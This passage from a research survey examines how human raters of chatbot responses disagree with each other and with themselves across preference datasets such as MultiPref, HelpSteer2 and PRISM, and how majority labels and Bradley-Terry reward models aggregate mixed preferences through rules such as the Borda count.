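Chew and colleagues describe two raters who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. Her labels are stable but wrong by her own standards. The statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* has one term for a rater's own interpretation of an item and another for her general tendencies, such as overlooking sarcasm. The formula alone cannot separate the two, because both make raters differ in their p_i and so increase self-agreement relative to between-rater agreement.

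### Reworded items and coherence across items

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three checks besides repeating the item. A developer can reword the item to look for constructed preferences, reorder the responses to catch raters who settle for the first acceptable one, or compare a rater's choices on different items that involve the same value.

Rewording works only if both versions ask for the same thing. In data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, one rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 out of 100 for harm and the other 0. They regard the requests as equivalent and the gap as a constructed preference, produced by the technical wording. They may be right, but she could also have clicked on the wrong end of the scale. Showing her both requests again would help to settle this, since she is unlikely to make the same slip twice.

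Rewording the question in a preference task is harder still, because asking which response is better is different from asking which one the rater prefers. The rater could reasonably call the detailed necklace reply better and still prefer the short one, so a changed answer wouldn't show that her preference was constructed.

A developer who knows which labels came from the same rater can check whether raters' choices are coherent across items. Nobody has to see an item twice, so memory of an earlier label isn't a concern. If the raters who chose the short necklace reply like brevity, they should tend to choose short replies to other requests. Their necklace votes wouldn't help predict their other votes if each vote were random, even with odds favouring one reply. Models that infer groups of like-minded raters depend on such links between votes on different items.

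A rater who always picks the shorter reply to finish sooner will look just as consistent as one who likes brevity. Chew and colleagues make the same point about pairs of raters who regularly agree. The two may hold a common view, but they may also share a shortcut, have learned from the same training examples, or both be experts in a group of novices. Chew and colleagues therefore call such patterns "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation. Inconsistent choices can also reflect real preferences, since someone may want brief advice about necklaces and lengthy advice about mortgages.

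### Written reasons that raters confirm or withdraw

The most direct test for a labelling error is to let the rater withdraw her label. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, a task in which raters assume that a passage is true and decide whether a statement is then true, false or neither.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a two-round procedure. In the first round, four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item more than one label, and they produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without the writers' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A label counted as an error for an item if none of the raters who had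 given it confirmed their own explanation.

In one item, the passage says that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neither" because the passage gives no upper limit, and both later confirmed that explanation. A third chose "false" because the passage mentions cents, not dollars, and a fourth chose "true". Both later withdrew their explanations. The first-round labels would have shown a 2-1-1 split, but not that half of the raters would change their minds.

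Across the 500 items, raters confirmed 89% of their own explanations. The number of different labels, counting each label once per item, fell from 878 to 749, which still left an average of 1.5 labels per item. The data thus contained both errors and disagreements that remained after raters took a second look. These proportions may not apply elsewhere, because the items came from a collection built around earlier disagreements.

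The rule for errors needs a change before it can help with vote shares, because one confirmed explanation is enough to keep a label for everyone who chose it. On an item about Jesuits in Asia, all four raters chose "false", and one later answered "I don't know" about her own explanation. The rule kept the label because the other three confirmed theirs. This is reasonable for listing an item's defensible labels, but an estimate of how many people hold each view has to account for each rater's own doubts.

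Confirming an explanation is also weaker evidence of a rater's choice than choosing the label again. In the newspaper item, two raters accepted the explanation for "false" although neither had chosen that label and the rater who wrote the explanation rejected it. A rater may similarly approve her old explanation because it is sensible, even if she would now choose a different label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have remembered their own explanations. The raters also read everyone else's explanations before judging, so some may have withdrawn a label because another rater's argument persuaded them or because they saw that no one else had chosen it.

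In a second analysis of the data, Chew and colleagues found that whether raters rejected their own explanations depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the item. They interpret this as a sign that the disagreements reflect stable differences between raters. It could also mean that some people admit mistakes more readily than others, in which case the error count depends partly on how willing raters are to withdraw their explanations. With only four raters, it is difficult to choose between these interpretations.

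Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect the procedure to work for other tasks but did not test it on any. For preference labels, it would probably work best when the rater's reason includes a checkable claim. A rater who wrote "A recommends gold without giving reasons" can reread A and find the reasons. A rater who wrote "I like short answers" has nothing to check, and will probably confirm her statement whether she consistently prefers short answers or only wrote it to fill in the box.

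### How strongly stability supports a real difference

Suppose five raters split three to two, and a month later, having forgotten their first labels, each gives the same label again. The chance of this is 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 3.5%, in the wavering population and 100% in the divided population. The result is about 29 times as likely if the raters are divided, so just five repeat labels provide strong evidence against wavering.

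Suppose that 40% of raters choose B because they misread A in the same way every time. They will repeat all their labels, just as they would if they really preferred B, so collecting more repeats can't distinguish between the two explanations. Stable labels are evidence of a real difference because they make wavering less likely, but they don't prove one. To establish that the difference is real, a developer also needs to know what the raters thought they were judging.

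## What studies of preference datasets have found

Few public datasets contain the repeated judgments that would show whether raters are inconsistent or disagree with each other, so researchers have mostly had to find other ways to tell. Zhang and colleagues read response pairs on which raters disagreed, and concluded that most of the disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than errors. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had scored the same or similar content more than once, and concluded that labels often don't reflect genuine preferences at all.

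### Split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally released with only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual labels with the support of the datasets' creators. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses, choosing one or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2, the forerunner of HelpSteer2-Preference, covers about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The raters scored the helpfulness of each response separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues worked out each rater's preference from the difference between the two scores. They treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

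*Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?* calls a pair of responses "diverging" if the raters disagreed about which they preferred and at least one had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters is low in both datasets, with a weighted κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

A single dissenter can make a pair diverge, so these rates don't mean that people are evenly divided about a quarter or more of all requests. Suppose that for every pair, 90% of people would choose response A. Ignoring ties and the strength of preferences, three raters would split on 27% of the pairs, four on 34% and five on 41%. The rate therefore also depends on how many raters judge each pair.

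Zhang and colleagues also found that one rater significantly preferred A and another significantly preferred B on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of diverging pairs overall but a larger share of strongly diverging ones. This may be because its raters could register a significant preference by giving two scores two points apart, without having to say that one response was significantly better.

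### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 diverging pairs at random from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
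| Verbosity | The long and short replies about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more and a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
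| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | An answer that recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Some disagreements had more than one cause. The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, an average of about 1.6 causes per disagreement. Verbosity is the most common cause in both. Disagreements about safety and about which of two refusals is better are frequent in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. The mix of causes is therefore likely to vary with the prompts a developer uses.

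The percentages are also rough. A share of 14% in a sample of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about seven points, and the coders didn't always agree. When only identical lists of causes counted as agreement, κ was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

The row for errors counts disagreements that Zhang and colleagues traced to a hallucination, garbled output or other mistake in a response. It doesn't measure the share of labels that raters got wrong, since some raters may have noticed the mistake and thought it trivial. Labelling errors can also occur in the other rows. If a rater skimmed the long necklace reply before voting, for example, a reader would probably attribute the vote to verbosity.

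Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters. Their list is therefore better evidence of how the responses differ than of why people chose as they did. Responses often differ in length even when raters agree. To tell whether length causes disagreement, we would want to know what share of unanimous pairs have an equally large difference in length. If that share were also around 40%, length would explain little of the disagreement.

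When Zhang and colleagues coded pairs that annotators disagreed on, they could find a sensible reason for preferring the losing response in most of them. This is evidence against carelessness as the main explanation, because such reasons would be hard to find if most disagreements came from careless votes on pairs with a clear winner.

### The same raters in two formats

The way a developer asks for a preference might affect agreement between raters as much as the responses do. Raters who compared responses directly for HelpSteer2-Preference reached a weighted κ of 0.489, against 0.389 for those who scored each response separately for HelpSteer2, but the two datasets are not a controlled comparison.

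In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair. Half the pairs were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, chose between them directly, with the items in a different order. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

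Agreement between raters was similar in both formats. κ for the choice between A, B and no preference was 0.38 with separate scores and 0.40 with direct comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable data.

The same students did both tasks, so we can also see how often each student's labels matched across the two. "Opposite choices" in the table means one label was for A and the other was for B. The remaining cases include at least one "no preference" label.

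| Labels compared | Same choice | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, separate scores | 54% | 14% |
| Two raters, direct comparison | 59% | 19% |
| One rater, both formats | 60% | 12% |

The students contradicted themselves nearly as often as they contradicted each other. If they had held stable, opposing preferences that didn't depend on the format, the last row would show far fewer opposite choices than the others. Agreement was somewhat higher within raters (κ = 0.50) than between them, so some differences were probably stable, but these seem to account for only part of the disagreement.

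Dsouza and Kovatchev next asked whether raters disagreed about the same pairs in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if two raters' labels were at least three points apart. About 10% of items in the scoring task and 13% in the comparison task met this definition. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. Chance alone would produce a little over 0.1. They conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

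The low overlap suggests that few of these pairs reliably divide people. It is weaker evidence that the format changed which pairs were contentious, because no student did the same task twice. Students might have changed many of their labels in a second round of direct comparisons, and that would have changed the contentious pairs too.

The researchers tried to settle the ambiguous pairs by pooling all four labels, and the result is also consistent with unstable votes. On pairs where the two direct comparisons had been far apart, adding the labels from the scoring task raised Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to κ, from −0.69 to −0.11. The raters appeared less opposed, but the pooled labels still didn't show which response they preferred.

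The study is less informative about the effect of the choice of raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by comparing the students with language models of up to eight billion parameters, and found an overlap in ambiguous items of less than 0.07. This is a reason not to use such models to predict where people will disagree, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer replaced one group of people with another.

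### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed scores out of 100 from two datasets, rather than choices between two responses. PRISM records how much people liked the responses in their conversations with chatbots. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were.

The team looked for inconsistencies by comparing the scores that the same rater gave to similar prompts. They measured similarity with a language model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and set a minimum of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

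Both figures include differences that a careful rater might intend. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response more than the other. A check on a wider pool from PRISM gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% at the same threshold, which Ghafouri and colleagues don't reconcile with the 19.9%. The rate in this pool stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. This suggests that many of the comparisons involve different responses, whose scores needn't match even when the prompts are identical.

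The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three of these pairs. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, such as a request for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. A rater who scores the prompts in one of these four pairs 20 points apart may therefore be consistent.

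Their closer analysis accounts for this by counting a rater as strongly inconsistent only if her scores for equivalent prompts are more than 30 points apart, or if she scores the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Only 78 of the 673 comparisons (11.6%) meet either condition. Among the equivalent pairs alone, the rate is 16.7%, ranging from 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the two requests about a nuclear reactor.

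Raters scored one reactor prompt 80 on average and the other 65. Random clicking wouldn't produce a shared shift like this. Either the wording swayed many raters in the same direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues suppose, or the raters saw a difference that the researchers had dismissed.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM that were true repeats, with the same prompt, response and chatbot. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers read each case and classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

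One rater scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, at 89 one time and 15 another. Ghafouri and colleagues saw nothing in the explanation that could justify the difference and called the scores a non-attitude. Another rater asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on writing a cookbook, and scored it 100 one time and 50 another. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this as a constructed preference, because the response could seem either thoughtful or irrelevant.

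The 57% refers to 25 of the 44 inconsistent repeats, not to a share of all labels. If PRISM contained 440 exact repeats, for example, and raters gave similar scores on the other 396, the 25 non-attitudes would be about 6% of all repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only inconsistent cases.

Their classification also depends heavily on content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into the non-attitude category, because the researchers couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. They take the strong link between content and category as support for their taxonomy, but the link exists largely because they used content to assign the categories. A rater might also score a greeting relative to the responses she has just seen, or click in the wrong place.

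### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that when they leave out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changes for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they measure inconsistency differently, without repeats or matched prompts.

The researchers first had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they then divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the rater had scored. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all their ratings, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

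But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives 90 to a request for methods of self-harm and 10 to a question about how to support a friend who self-harms. Another gives 80 to both because she dislikes the topic. The measure counts the rater who distinguished between the prompts as less consistent.

This might also explain why raters with low ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The higher scores could instead come from people who condemn a whole theme and score even its harmless prompts highly, which raises their average and lowers their variance.

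In a simulation, researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since both halves changed some verdicts, rater inconsistency alone may not explain the changes. Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how many verdicts change just because different people vote.

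Whatever the ratio measures, the results give developers a reason to be careful about filtering, because removing raters on plausible statistical grounds can change which prompts count as harmful. It is also hard to identify the raters in advance. The raters' ratios formed a continuous range with no separate group of bad raters, and demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation.

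### Mostly not error, often not a preference

Zhang and colleagues and Ghafouri and colleagues can both be right about the same vote. If a rater chooses the short necklace reply only because she has just read several long ones, her preference is constructed, but her label isn't an error. Zhang and colleagues would attribute the disagreement to verbosity, but they wouldn't detect that she might choose the long reply tomorrow.

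The two studies also contain more detail about different kinds of content than their headline claims suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 repeats in PRISM as non-attitudes, all of which concerned generic exchanges or factual questions. Of the remaining 19, one was factual and 18 involved opinions, values or requests to produce something. They classified 13 of these 18 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as genuine. These 18 are closer to the requests on which Zhang and colleagues found disagreements about style and taste.

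The two studies conflict mostly over whether people who disagree about length, format or tone have stable preferences or form them on the spot. Neither can settle this, because Zhang and colleagues have no repeated ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues chose theirs because the scores had changed.

### Asking the same raters again

A more direct test is to show raters the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of this kind, in which participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

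People who had called a response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), compared with 59% for slight preferences. With such a small sample, this gap could easily be due to chance. Even so, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses only the strong preferences to test its models. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Each participant also judged only their own questions, so agreement between raters can't be measured and compared with the 68%.

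This much instability could produce many split votes in a dataset like MultiPref, even if raters had no stable differences. Suppose all raters have the same odds of choosing response A, and each repeats her choice 74% of the time. By the formula for self-agreement, about 85% of votes then go to the more popular response. Four such raters would split on about 49% of pairs, more than the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found. The calculation ignores ties, and MultiPref's raters may have been more consistent than it assumes, but it shows that a high rate of diverging pairs is not by itself evidence of stable differences.

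Raters for other datasets may be more consistent in their own judgments. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so by the same formula they should agree with themselves at least that often if they judged the same items again from scratch.

In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, annotators tried to predict the reactions that people had recorded to their own conversations. One annotator turned out to have taken part in one of the seven pilot conversations. Weeks later, she matched 60% of her own pairwise choices, compared with 64% of strangers' choices in the other six conversations. On yes-or-no questions, she matched 81% of her own answers and 73% of other people's. One person and one conversation can't establish a general rate, but the case shows why a rater's earlier label may be a poor predictor of even her own later view.

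Raters sometimes have a view even when their scores change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored a set of images twice, six months apart. Weighted κ between the rounds was 0.54, and most changes were to a neighbouring score. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the rater had refined her judgement rather than scored at random. That is possible, but a rater with only a rough preference would also mostly switch to neighbouring scores.

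Some dataset builders repeat questions to decide how much weight to give each annotator's labels. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which concerns how robots should behave around people, all participants judged the same 20 scenarios more than once, and those who changed their answers less had more influence on the combined result. This reduces the effect of careless clicking, but it also gives less influence to careful people who find a scenario hard to decide.

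*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, while those who reread a response were more likely to agree. The researchers interpret going back and forth as indecision. If they are right, some split votes come from raters who found the choice close, and we should expect them to change their minds more often than raters who firmly prefer short replies.

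In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are reversed. Fifty people compared chatbot responses and then explained each decision. In 200 cases, four per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They failed to notice in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

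Wu takes this as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering. But the experiment doesn't show that participants would have chosen differently on a second look. They couldn't see the two responses side by side on the explanation page, and some may have trusted the page over their memory. Some explanations described the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that these participants remembered something of their first judgement without reporting the swap.

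The result is a bigger problem for written reasons, because if people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater held the preference she describes. Asking the MultiPref raters why they preferred the short necklace reply would have given Zhang and colleagues more information than the responses alone, but it wouldn't have shown whether those raters would choose the short reply again.

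## What a majority label and a single score do with mixed preferences

Developers rarely know why raters disagreed about a particular pair of responses. Majority voting is attractive partly because it seems to give the right label anyway. The argument for it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied it to juries in 1785. The argument assumes that each pair has a right answer, that each rater picks it more often than not, and that raters err independently.

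### The jury argument

Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time. With five raters, exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With three raters the figure is 78.4%, and it approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

The argument works well when labelling errors are separate slips, such as one rater misreading a sum and another skimming a paragraph, but less well when raters share a mistake. Suppose 15% of pairs contain a false statement that every rater misses, and each rater is right on about 82% of the others. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of five is now right only 81.5% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise this above 85%. If only 40% of raters notice a subtle flaw, a majority of five finds the right answer only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

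Non-attitudes, or answers from raters who have no preference, do little harm to the majority label as long as some raters have a preference and those who do agree. If 40% of raters prefer A and the rest choose at random, each vote goes to A with probability 0.7, and the majority of five is A 83.7% of the time. If no rater has a preference, the majority label is equally likely to be A or B.

If raters construct their preferences as they answer, the assumption that their judgments are independent can fail, because they usually all read the same instructions. If the wording makes everyone think of thoroughness, hiring more raters only gives a more precise estimate of what people choose with thoroughness in mind.

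When raters read the prompt differently or have real differences in preference, there may be no single right answer. For an underspecified prompt, the majority vote favors the response that suits the more common reading. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, a majority of five raters will choose A 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters will do so 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the developer more certain about which group is larger, but gives no reason to think that group is right.

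### Evidence that wrong labels damage training

Some labels are wrong, and training on them makes a model worse. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a chatbot's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the chatbot's responses to those of a baseline. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a more reliable subset of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, led to better chatbots than models trained on the whole dataset.

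*RLTHF* (2025) describes a more drastic test, in which the researchers reversed every human label that differed from their model's, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Chatbots trained on the reversed labels had win rates of 55.7% and 60.2%, respectively, against the model they started from, and did better than chatbots trained on the original labels. The researchers conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

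That is plausible, but a reward model mostly learns the more common preference, so the labels that conflict with its scores probably include sincere minority preferences. Reversing those labels makes the data more uniform and could raise the win rate with any judge who shares the majority's taste. The same doubt applies to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), where an automatic error detector flags 39% of HH-RLHF as possibly noisy. The researchers note that preference data relies on subjective judgement.

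Researchers who flip labels themselves avoid this doubt because they know which labels they changed. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, uses flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. Such experiments show how well a method handles added errors, but not how many of the original labels were errors.

*When Human Preferences Flip* states the error view as a formula. A rater first forms a true intention, which favours A with probability p, and then something such as a distraction flips her label with probability ε:

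P(label is A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A 60% vote for A could therefore come from either a unanimous preference with 40% of labels flipped or a real 60-40 split. To tell these cases apart, Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the flip rate ε from features of the responses, including their average length and the difference in length. They reason that long responses tire raters and cause mistakes. But length was also the most common apparent cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so a high estimate of ε might instead reflect real differences in taste. When the estimate exceeds 0.5, their training method can treat the label as its opposite.

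Models that estimate each rater's reliability have a similar problem. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes one of these, Crowd-BT, as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one using the reward scores and the other using the same scores with their signs reversed. Suppose most raters prefer long replies and one always chooses short ones. The reversed scores fit her labels best, so Crowd-BT would treat her as reliably wrong and count her votes for short replies as evidence for long ones.

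### Hidden context and the Borda count

A developer could instead train on every vote. This keeps the minority's choices in the data, but the reward model still gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this score means when hidden context affects the votes. The model's only inputs are the prompt and the responses, so hidden context includes the rater's identity and the criterion the rater had in mind.

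They proved that the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average share of the vote against the other responses.

Suppose a prompt has three responses. 60% of raters rank them A-B-C, and 40% rank them B-C-A.

| Pair | Votes for the first response | Best prediction from single scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
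| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both of the others, so it is the majority's favourite. The Borda scores are

- A: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

so B comes first. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response against itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.) If we set A's score to 0, the Bradley-Terry scores that fit the votes best are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

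The two rankings match because of how training changes the scores. The optimiser raises A's score if A wins more votes than the model predicts, and lowers it if A wins fewer. It stops when the average prediction for each response equals its average share of the vote. The predictions for A are 42% and 78%, which average 60%, the same as its average vote share. A response with a higher score also has a higher average prediction, so its average vote share, and therefore its Borda score, must be higher too.

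A benchmark with majority labels would mark this reward model wrong on the A-B pair, giving it an accuracy of two out of three. The model does underestimate the share of votes for A over B, predicting 42% when the true share is 60%. But no other set of scores fits the votes better overall, and scoring A above B to match the majority label would make the fit worse.

A isn't obviously the better response to give everyone, either. All raters put B first or second, while 40% put A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over those with a narrow majority. Critics of the Borda count say it therefore rewards blandness.

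Halpern and colleagues also point out that reducing the votes to majority labels before training changes the voting rule. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. Two developers with the same votes could therefore train reward models that disagree about the best response, and the benchmark would give a perfect score only to the model trained without the minority's votes.

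The Borda ranking also depends on which responses the developer collects. In the example, B does well because every rater prefers it to C. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A would come first, even though the raters' preferences stayed the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This matters in practice because, as Halpern and colleagues note, a language model often produces many paraphrases of the same answer, and each counts as a separate opponent.

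Raters who understood the system could also exploit it. If the 60% who rank the responses A-B-C reported A-C-B instead, the Borda scores would become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and their favourite, A, would win.

These results assume unlimited votes and a separate score for every response. If a prompt has only two responses, as in MultiPref, each response's Borda score is its vote share, and a model that could score every response freely would score the majority's choice higher. The two rules can differ when raters compare more than two responses to the same prompt, or when the model applies what it has learned from one prompt to another.

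Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the scores rank responses in the same order as the average value people place on them. This assumption would be reasonable if raters were merely imprecise, but it fails when some responses divide people more than others.

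### Strength of preference

Neither majority labels nor Borda scores show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose we could measure everyone's preferences on a common scale, and the 60% who prefer A value it 1 point more than B, while the 40% who prefer B value it 5 points more than A. On average, B is worth 1.4 points more. If the majority valued A 5 points more and the minority valued B 1 point more, the vote would still be 60-40, but A would be worth 2.6 points more on average.

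Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families. A reward model trained on their votes leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but students who need the money may not learn how to afford college.

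Vote shares don't give enough information to infer how strongly people prefer A or B, even if people who care more about a difference choose more consistently. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with her own scores. If everyone scores A 0.4 points above B, A gets 60% of the votes. A also gets 60% if 65% of people score it 2.5 points above B and the other 35% score B 10 points above A. The average score difference favours A in the first population and B in the second. The vote share would be almost the same if the 35% preferred B by 5 points instead of 10, because they would choose B almost every time either way.

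Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can rank responses by average value from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many are collected. Their proof assumed that people always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any model in which the probability of a choice varies smoothly with the difference in value, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of user.

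Knowing which labels came from the same rater helps. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each rater are enough to estimate how much preferences vary, and they use that estimate to make an approximate correction. If every type of user labels every pair, they can recover the average exactly, given unlimited data. But their method then learns only from pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no method of the same kind can use the other pairs.

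Maximizing average value is also a debatable goal. In another of their examples, a third of users love long summaries and see no value in short ones, a third have the opposite taste, and a third mildly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average value, but a reward model trained on the votes would choose medium, which beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but a developer who had to give everyone the same summary might reasonably choose medium too. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it means catering to people with the most extreme views.

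### Reward models on contested pairs

In principle, a single-score model can still show that people disagree about a pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two scores. If the model predicted every vote share correctly, the gap would be about 0.4 for a 60-40 split and much larger for a unanimous pair.

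Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained models behave like this. They built reward models for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training some on combined labels and others on every individual label. They tested each model on 500 pairs it hadn't seen. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models to predict the raters' helpfulness scores directly.

The regression model trained on combined labels scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.22 points on pairs with diverging preferences and 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in both directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models are about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. The gaps were 15 to 22% smaller on contested pairs, but a developer could hardly tell from a gap of 1.34 that the raters were strongly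 divided.

Training on every vote didn't solve the problem, because it made the Bradley-Terry model less confident in general. On MultiPref, the model's average confidence in its own choice fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties.

A small gap between two responses' scores can mean that the raters are divided or that they agree the responses are equally good. The regression model's smallest gaps, 0.86 points on average, were on pairs that most raters called a tie.

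Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects contested pairs. Suppose we randomly pick one strongly contested pair and one pair from the rest, and guess that the pair with the smaller gap is the contested one. AUROC is the probability that this guess is right. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

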